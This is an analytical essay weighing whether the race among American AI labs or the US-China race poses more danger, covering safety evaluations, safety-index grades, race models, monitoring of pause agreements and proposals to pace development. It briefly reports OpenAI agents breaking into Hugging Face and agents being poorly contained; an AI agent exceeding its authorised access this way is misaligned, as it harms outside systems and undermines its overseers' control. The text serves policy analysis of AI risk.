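UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks either. It completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on a target, whereas the most capable American models did so in about 20. So Kimi K3 was less dangerous than the best American models would be without their safeguards.

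The two institutes published these results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot put the model online and four days before its deadline for letting anyone download it. If they had found something alarming, there would have been very little time to act on it, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

CAISI's comparison favours the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its service. Anyone else who downloads GLM-5.2 can also run it without those filters, and can remove its built-in refusals. The results are therefore a fair guide to how the public can misuse the model, but a less fair guide to how much effort Z.ai put into safety.

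Neither assessment shows that the race with the United States caused these weaknesses. Z.ai and Moonshot release open-weight models partly to attract users, and they compete with each other as well as with American labs. A developer several months behind the frontier may also think that its models add little to the danger existing models already pose, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause about rivals.

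The claim that Chinese labs release their models sooner after training has even less support. scaling01 allows an extra month for longer American safety testing, but this is only a suspicion, and checking it would require knowing when labs finished training, which they seldom publish. Moonshot's plan to release Kimi K3's parameters within 11 days of launch doesn't show how much time passed between training and launch.

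### American and Chinese developers in one index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the broadest comparison. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in July 2026, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. No company got an overall grade above C+. These are the grades for the American and Chinese developers:

| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
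|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

American developers score better on average than Chinese ones, but the gap among American developers is wider than the gap between the two countries' averages. If a C counts as 2 and a D as 1, Anthropic's six grades average about 2.5 and xAI's less than 0.5. The Chinese companies average between 0.2 and 0.7, and two of them score higher than xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba also score higher than Meta on current harms, the category for problems that existing models cause.

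Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs closest to each other at the frontier, have the best overall scores. This counts against the idea that a close rival makes a developer careless, and fits better with the experiment in which players who fell behind took more risks. But the leaders also have more money for safety staff, and their more capable models need more protection. The index also compares companies at one moment, so a leader can score well while its standards are slipping. Anthropic had an A- for both governance and information sharing in the earlier edition that Bug describes, and now has a B and a B+, although the institute may also have changed its criteria.

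Some of the low grades reflect secrecy. NDTV reports that xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. The institute acknowledged in that earlier edition that China's stricter national rules on AI may explain why Chinese companies score poorly on Western measures of self-governance and transparency. Companies bound by such rules have less need to publish promises. This explanation is more convincing for governance than for risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies failed and CAISI's tests found real weaknesses.

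### Decisions made by companies and decisions made by governments

American officials openly cite the rivalry with China when they argue for speed. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours notes, and David Sacks argued that "every month counts". In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

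These statements include no example of a developer dropping a safety step. A government that declines to regulate leaves testing to the companies but doesn't order them to test less. OpenAI's pauses show that a lab can slow down without a law requiring it.

Officials haven't always acted as if every month counted, either. While he was AI czar, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, the New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping AI policy, though Sacks says ethics officials had approved this. Nvidia argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But by the Institute for Progress's conversion, doubling Chinese labs' compute would shorten the US lead by 3.25 months, far longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in August. Anyone willing to accept that loss for the sake of chip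 sales has a weak case against a few weeks of safety testing.

Although national security has served as an argument against delay, concern for it has also led the same government to slow American labs down. In June 2026 it stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models to foreigners for about two and a half weeks because of what they could do in cyber attacks. It then asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*.

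Bans on military use come closest to being a safeguard that companies dropped for a government. According to the Future of Life Institute, several developers that once had such bans have gradually reversed course. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's technology after a disagreement over AI safety. But the American government reportedly used that technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, so competition with China is a doubtful explanation.

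The table sorts the main cases by who made the decision and grades the evidence that a rival was the reason:

| Decision | Who made it | Nearest rival at the time | Evidence that the rival was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cut to days (April 2025) | OpenAI | Google, then ahead | Fairly strong: insiders' accounts, but anonymous |
| Safeguards may fall if a rival's do (April 2025) | OpenAI | Google, then ahead | Strong, but only a permission |
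| Pause only with a significant lead (February 2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI, then ahead in released models | Strong, but no known case of a skipped pause |
| Agents poorly contained (summer 2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other | Weak: haste not a stated cause |
| Astra released after inconclusive tests (September 2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic, about level | Moderate: timing and incentives |
| Weak safeguards on open-weight models (summer 2026) | Z.ai and Moonshot | Each other, and American labs months ahead | Weak: other explanations fit as well |
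| Rejection of a slowdown (2025–2026) | White House | China, months behind | Strong, but no particular safety step dropped |

All the cases in which a company changed its own tests or rules with a rival in mind come from the race between American labs. This is partly because American labs publish more and have more employees who talk to journalists. If a Chinese lab halved its testing to catch up with OpenAI, outsiders might have no way to find out.

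The government's decisions still affect safety inside the labs. People Matters reports that OpenAI now argues for common standards so that careful developers don't lose out to careless ones. A binding rule for all American labs would ease the pressure they put on each other, but officials have cited China as a reason not to slow them down. So the race with China may have done most of its harm so far by leaving the race among American labs unrestrained.

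## Which race has more at stake, and which is easier to restrain?

The American labs are much closer to each other than to China. The race with China can therefore be the more dangerous one only if losing would matter far more to the two countries than to the companies, or if that race brings dangers that don't depend on anyone cutting corners.

### The race model applied to both gaps

Armstrong and colleagues did not apply their formula to real developers. The calculation below does so purely as an illustration, because the gaps are the only numbers in it that anyone has measured. Let L be the leader's lead in months, T the months it would lose by doing all the safety work it could skip, and e the follower's enmity. The leader's safety settles at

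L / (e × T),

or at 1 if the result is higher than that. The risk of disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety.

In September 2026 the best American lab was roughly a month ahead of the second, and Chinese models have trailed the frontier by seven months on average. Nobody knows T. OpenAI once spent six months testing GPT-4, which suggests one value. Another comes from Gan, who assumes that a twelve-month pause, taken once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The table gives the risk of disaster for both values:

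| Enmity (e) | American labs (L = 1), T = 6 | American labs (L = 1), T = 12 | US and China (L = 7), T = 6 | US and China (L = 7), T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 92% | 0% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 88% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

With twelve months of safety work, a commercial enmity of 0.1 and a national enmity of 0.7 both give a 17% risk. Whenever both races carry some risk, they are equally risky if national enmity is seven times commercial enmity. Enmity can't go above 1 in the model, so the national race can be riskier only if commercial enmity is below one seventh, or about 0.14.

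If full safety takes only six months, the race between the countries is never riskier than the race among American labs. A Chinese lab seven months behind could drop every precaution, save six months and still lose, so it poses no threat to the leader, however much it minds losing. But if safety work takes years, both leads are too small to matter much. Gan's common rule for American labs adds 51 months to an 18-month race. With T at 51 and enmity at 1, the risk is 98% among American labs and 86% between the countries.

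The factor of seven also depends on how one measures the gaps. American rivals have typically taken a little over three months to match a new record, while scaling01 forecast that the leading Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview after about nine months. If the leads are three and nine months, national enmity would need to be only three times as great as commercial enmity.

Some observers would call the two races equally close. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.) If so, only enmity decides which race is riskier. Kimi K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index fits the claim, but the ECI put the same model about five months behind. Kimi K3 also fell from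 third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### A leader with several rivals

The leading American lab is in both races at once, and each of its rivals has its own breaking point. A rival tries to overtake as soon as the leader's safety rises above L/(eT) for that rival. Since T is the same for all of them, the rival with the lowest L/e limits how careful the leader can be. Here is an invented example with twelve months of safety work:

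| Rival | Leader's lead (L) | Rival's enmity (e) | L/e | Highest safety the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second American lab | 1 month | 0.2 | 5 | 42% |
| Best Chinese lab | 7 months | 0.9 | 7.8 | 65% |
| Third American lab | 2 months | 0.2 | 10 | 83% |

The leader's safety is 42%, because the second American lab would overtake the leader if safety were any higher. If those two labs made a binding agreement not to undercut each other, safety would rise to 65%. The Chinese lab would then set the limit, so adding the third American lab to the agreement would not raise safety further. If the United States instead doubled its lead over China, the leader's safety would stay at 42%, because the second American lab would still be only a month behind.

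### What would a company lose?

No one has measured commercial enmity directly, but Gan's model implies a value. Each lab has 1 unit at stake whoever wins, and the winner gains 3 more. A catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. The loser therefore ends up with three quarters less than the winner, which is an enmity of 0.75. Gan also tries a smaller and a larger prize, which correspond to enmities of 0.5 and 0.9. At any of these values, national enmity would have to be well above 1 for the race with China to be as risky as the race between labs at seven times the distance. But Gan had no data from which to estimate the size of the prize.

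Investors' valuations suggest a much lower figure. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November, and OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If those were the values of first and second place, second place would be worth a sixth less than first, for an enmity of about 0.17. That is probably too low. If investors expect one company to dominate eventually, OpenAI's valuation includes its chance of being that company and would collapse if it lost for good.

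A company's hostility toward its rivals can also change with its need for money. If OpenAI fell behind in the months before its stock listing, it could have less money for chips and therefore build a weaker next model. A lab that could accept second place over several years might still be desperate to avoid it in a particular quarter.

Some people inside the labs may fear more than lost sales. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think that whoever builds superintelligence first, whether a state or a private organisation, could take over the world. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator at home. A lab whose leaders believed this about a rival would have enmity close to 1, even if the market had room for both companies. It is unknown how many lab leaders believe this.

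### What would a country lose?

A country that loses the race might lose its ability to defend itself. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts worry that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave a nuclear power without a deterrent. That possibility raises national enmity and also creates a danger of war that the formula leaves out.

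War could start by miscalculation. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have only imprecise tests of AI capability, so each side might believe it would win. Hidden cyberattacks make miscalculation more likely, because a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy had already broken into its systems. A weaker state that was losing ground might also hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

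War could also start deliberately. States have attacked rivals before to stop them gaining a decisive advantage, and a country could attack its rival's data centres for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen: policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

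This reasoning relies on history and on a technology that doesn't exist yet, and Rendall and colleagues concede that the effects are very hard to predict. Still, the national race carries a danger of war that the race between OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't, because the companies can't bomb each other. A loss of control over AI would be just as harmful whichever race led to it.

Countries have more at stake, but not necessarily higher enmity, which Roussel and colleagues define as the winner's advantage divided by 1 plus the harm from a disaster. If the leader is seven months ahead and safety work takes twelve months, the follower threatens the leader only if its enmity is above 7/12, or about 0.58. Even a government that thought the winner would take everything would be below that level if it considered disaster at least 0.72 times as bad as victory would be good. A government that took the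 risk of extinction seriously would be far below it.

The dangerous belief is that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive advantage and would be easy to control. A government that dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would not fear disaster, but it would not expect that advantage either.

### Is China racing at all?

The formula depends on how much the follower minds losing, so it matters whether China is trying to win. Chinese labs are certainly trying to stay near the frontier. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours strict chip controls, told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that China was using "every avenue available" to keep its lag to six to eight months. He cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American labs. ByteDance's founder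 seems to want to overtake Claude, since he has reportedly complained that copying it makes that hard.

The Chinese state invests in some of these labs, and ABC News reports that top Chinese leaders want AI to develop faster and the country to rely on its own technology. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

A country can want good AI quickly without trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. China's best models are mostly free for anyone to download, which would be a strange choice for a government that wanted sole possession of the technology. By contrast, a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the explicit aim of reaching artificial general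 intelligence first.

Chinese leaders also talk about controlling AI's risks and want a global framework for doing so, according to ABC News. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security. He named Claude and GPT as systems that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. His fear is mainly about what others might do to China with AI, and it could as easily lead China to speed up as to be more cautious.

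Chip purchases are ambiguous evidence too. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to develop its own chips but was probably many years behind. A government determined to win within two years would presumably buy every chip it could get, so the low orders may mean that China expects a much longer contest and is accepting weaker models now in exchange for independence later. But Chinese labs have also been renting better chips abroad, so they needed the H200 less than the chip shortage at home suggests.

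The public evidence fits a state-backed commercial race to match American models much better than a national race to build superintelligence. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to win would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, but they still worry that talk of a race could provoke one.

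### Restraining American labs

The US government can bind all American labs, and it showed in June 2026 that it could stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers almost at once. That power matters because labs find it hard to restrain themselves. In Gan's model of three labs, a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. A rule that bound all three and delayed the end of the race by at most twelve months would reduce the risk of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 47%.

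Federal law is the obvious way to impose such a rule. A state could do so in part, because companies that want to do business in a large state must obey its laws, but Congress can override state law. Neither can regulate labs in China, which is the usual objection to any regulation. When Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

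What the administration has produced instead is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Gan describes four layers of control that each company promises to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyber security and biological threats;
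- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text leaves open turning the four layers into law later. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects it to make labs somewhat safer but not slower. If audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same 25% share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

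Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is easier to sustain when rivals quickly learn about each other's unreleased models. Outside auditors could provide that information, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits. If an auditor found that OpenAI had secretly sped up and told only OpenAI's board, Anthropic wouldn't learn of it from the audit.

The labs could also agree on a common pace among themselves, but antitrust law makes that risky. Competitors may not agree to raise prices or restrict output, and a promise to delay better models looks a little like restricting output. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which officials judge certain joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harm to competition. Safety standards seem likely to do well under that test, but a shared speed limit is more doubtful. Gan also cites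 a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. A government speed limit would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal.

### Restraining two governments

No authority stands above the United States and China, so they can only restrain each other by agreement. So far they have agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They agreed to the talks, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which are nearly identical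 except that Beijing calls the technology AI.

On 10 November, The Straits Times reports, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. Such a dialogue addresses the danger of war by miscalculation fairly directly. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not an attack. The dialogue does little about the pressure to cut corners, because neither side has promised to slow down or to test more.

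Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that a human should always be involved in major military actions, AsiaOne reports. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its chip restrictions, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think those restrictions threaten the improvement in relations. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead.

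A real limit on development would need verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop advancing their AI, continue safety research and pay for monitoring. One country starts six months behind the other. If it secretly kept working from the start of the pause, it would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level, which gives the leader time to notice and respond.

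That time shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. After 24 months, a cheating follower would need only 5.7 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Eventually that costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example this happens when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, so how long the pause can last depends on the cost of monitoring:

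| Conditions | Months before the agreement becomes unsustainable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matched safety research that each can verify | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0 |

A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So the more alike the countries are, the harder it is to keep an agreement between them. By the same reasoning, American labs would find it even harder to police each other, since they are only weeks apart and have similar resources. But they don't need to, because a government can inspect all of them and punish any that cheat.

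Gan assumed the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the months in the table are only an example. The model also counts monitoring only as an expense, but inspections can reveal military secrets, and Gan cites research that gives this as one reason arms control is rare. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would make counting chips much less useful.

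They are more hopeful about sharing safety research, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This kind of sharing doesn't require either side to trust the other or to slow down.

### The best case for each answer

**The domestic race is the greater danger.** The rival that could overtake the leader next month is American, as are all the companies known to have changed their own tests or rules with a rival in mind. In the race model, the US-China race can be worse only if companies hardly mind losing to each other, and the labs' behaviour doesn't suggest that. The domestic race is also the one a single government could restrain by law, so leaving it alone wastes the easiest opportunity to reduce the risk. The main weakness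 of this case is that it covers only accidents caused by haste and leaves out war. The model also would not predict that OpenAI would pause training in August, when Anthropic was almost level.

**The national race is the greater danger.** McGuire argues that while China stays close behind, it will be extremely difficult, and perhaps unwise, for American politicians to impose rules that let China catch up. He also expects China to cut corners as long as it thinks it can reach the frontier. A president might then have to choose between stopping American AI from hacking companies and keeping the country's technological lead. He proposes denying China American chips so that the lead grows and leaves time for careful regulation. Another argument for this view is that conflicts between countries can lead to war, whereas companies can settle theirs through courts and regulators.

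McGuire's plan works only if the United States uses its longer lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt it would, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Tighter chip controls could also make China more hostile and the dialogue less useful. No Chinese lab is known to have dropped a precaution to catch up with the United States.

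**The two races cannot be separated.** The United States can't credibly promise China a slowdown that it can't impose on its own companies, and the White House accord lets those companies set their own pace. Officials refuse to impose a slowdown because of the race with China. Each race therefore blocks the best remedy for the other. American labs also compete by releasing models that Chinese labs learn from, so the domestic race helps keep the race with China close.

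Gan's calculations give this view some support. If the follower keeps racing, some rules that make American labs safer increase the risk to the world as a whole. A monthly cap on risk is one example, because it slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when AI is most capable and the follower can catch up. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for other uses avoids much of this problem by spreading the delay more evenly. The result depends on the follower racing at full speed whatever the leader does. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the United States could regulate its own labs first with much less to fear.

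## Could American labs slow down without losing the lead over China?

The best American models are roughly six to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. But a lab that spent those months on safety alone, while its American rivals kept going, would lose first place to one of them long before China caught up. If all the American labs slowed down together, they could use much of their lead over China for safety work. The industry uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing frontier development without ending it.

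### Who would slow down, and by how much?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but it sets no limit on the pace of AI development. The international effort would presumably involve China.

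OpenAI endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's prediction that frontier development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman went a little further on a podcast, saying developers might have to slow down to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

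The Institute for Progress (IFP) turned the staff's request into an if-then rule. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed one would have a reason to move computing power and staff from that research into safety work or new uses for existing models. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP also wants to lengthen the lead over China first, partly through better protection of model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run a model).

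Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on making AI behave as intended. His plan has three steps. Each lab gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks labs could slow down without giving up the American lead, but he also wants chip controls and protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He admits that the lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*.

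A second essay on 30 November announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also wants a law that makes each lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

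In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) proposes that the United States cap the computing power that labs use for research and development, while letting them deploy as much AI as they like. He doesn't set a specific cap, but suggests that labs could match Chinese research spending or spend twice as much. His plan assumes that the American advantage in chips will last.

The AI Futures Project wants the most drastic slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the group's proposal to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American labs would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China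 down. The group thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

### Some delays are smaller than they sound

Lifland's group has modelled how much Amodei's measures would delay both AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
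|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide distributions. The top row is also based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

In the same model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the lab's other research continues. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not stopped its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time. If the pause delays the frontier by only a few days, it also shortens the lead over China by only a few days. Anthropic's commercial position may suffer more,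 because customers care when the next model comes out.

### What a limit on computing power would cost

ChinaTalk credits Lifland's group, Parrack and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment with working out how the United States might pace AI development, but says nobody had combined their work with the estimates of distillation to ask how pacing would affect Chinese AI. Its own analysis, from December 2026, starts with China six to seven months behind, not counting a further American lead of perhaps two months from unreleased models. Without fast-following, meaning every way a follower gains from a leader's progress, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

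In the first of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, the government limits how much compute labs can use, or how far they can use AI to automate their research. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so giving up a large share of their compute could set labs back less than one might expect. If having 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs adds 13 months to the American lead, each halving of American compute removes 3.25 months.

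What remains of the lead depends on how copying works. IFP estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 of the 13 months, which could mean a fixed 6.5 months or half of whatever the lead would otherwise be:

| Compute that American labs keep | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if it recovers a fixed 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
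| Half | 8 times | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

Followers can't copy what the leader doesn't have, so they should gain less from copying as the lead shrinks. For deep cuts, the column in which they recover half is therefore more plausible. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, and a cut by half is consistent with that on either assumption.

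A measure that preserves most of the lead also gains little time. Halving the labs' compute delays the American frontier by 3.25 months and shortens the lead by the same amount. Gaining a year this way would require American labs to give up about twelve of every thirteen chips, and gaining two years would require a cut of more than 99%.

The loss also depends on the type of limit. If American labs could use only half of their compute as the total kept growing, they would lose 3.25 months of their lead once. If the government instead froze their compute at today's level, they would lose 3.25 months each time Chinese labs doubled theirs.

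All of this holds only if compute keeps producing progress at the past rate. If it doesn't, halving compute could set labs back by two months to a little over five. Labs would presumably drop their least useful experiments first, which would make the delay shorter than the formula implies. The delay would be longer if AI took over the research, because cutting compute would then also reduce the labor available for research.

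Ordinary precautions would cause a much smaller delay. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published by Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. These demands would require large labs to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons, and tell the government if they could. If halving a lab's compute sets it back 3.25 months, losing 2% sets it back about three days.

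### Why holding models back may preserve the lead

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Suppose copying American models saves Chinese labs about six months. If American labs hold each model for six extra months, Chinese labs get new models to copy roughly six months later, so the real gap between the two countries may hardly change.

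The result depends on how closely Chinese progress follows American releases. Suppose that American labs now release models two months after building them, and that Chinese models are seven months behind the released ones. A six-month hold would then leave these gaps:

| American lead over China | Before the hold | If Chinese progress depends entirely on releases | If it doesn't depend on them |
|---|---|---|---|
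| Best unreleased American models | 9 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Best released American models | 7 months | 7 months | 1 month |

The lead in unreleased models doesn't shrink in either case, because American labs haven't slowed development. ChinaTalk expects a delay in releases to preserve that lead and possibly widen it. But if Chinese progress turned out not to depend on releases (the bottom row), the delay would create a political problem. Customers and politicians would see Chinese models a month behind American ones and would probably conclude that the policy had failed.

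Capabilities still grow as fast as before, so this isn't really pacing, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. It gives labs more time to test a model for misuse by the public, but does nothing about what the model might do inside the lab. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not been released. IFP also warns that power could become concentrated in a company if the models it uses itself get further ahead of the ones everyone else can buy.

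A limit on research has the opposite weakness, because a lab that slows its research but still sells its best model lets Chinese labs copy that model until they catch up. This is a reason to combine the two measures, which ChinaTalk considers possible. Amodei's waiting period has some of the same effect as a hold, but on the lab's own research.

### "An extra year or two" against seven months

A short, complete stop can use up as much of the lead as a long, partial slowdown. A lab that stops for seven months, or works at half speed for 14, ends up seven months behind where it would have been. If China doesn't slow down too, a seven-month lead is five months too short for Amodei's extra year and 17 months too short for two years.

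The next table adds up what else could fill the difference, using the Institute for Progress's conversion:

| Source of time | Months | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in released models | 7 | 7 |
| Further lead in unreleased models | 2 | 9 |
| Complete end to distillation | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Loss of a third of China's best compute | 1.9 | 17.4 |

The last row refers to rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these are about a third of the compute China can use for frontier models, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. The new American rule is supposed to restrict Chinese access to them. The article estimates that the rule adds six months of lead, not two, which would bring the total to 21.5 months. It also expresses doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

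So one extra year looks possible if the United States can stop most of the copying, but two years doesn't, even if everything works. These totals also assume that American labs use up their whole lead and let China catch up, which Amodei doesn't want.

Projecting forward gives American labs slightly more time. If Moonshot stays on its July trend, it will match Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in about a year, so American labs could pause at that level for about that long before losing their lead. This is a guess from one trend line.

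Labs could also get more safety work done each month. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees, UA.News reports. AI might also help with this work. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%, each in about five to seven days. Even with such help, Lifland's group doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. If that is right, no realistic lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China could provide enough time.

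### Do Chinese labs need American releases?

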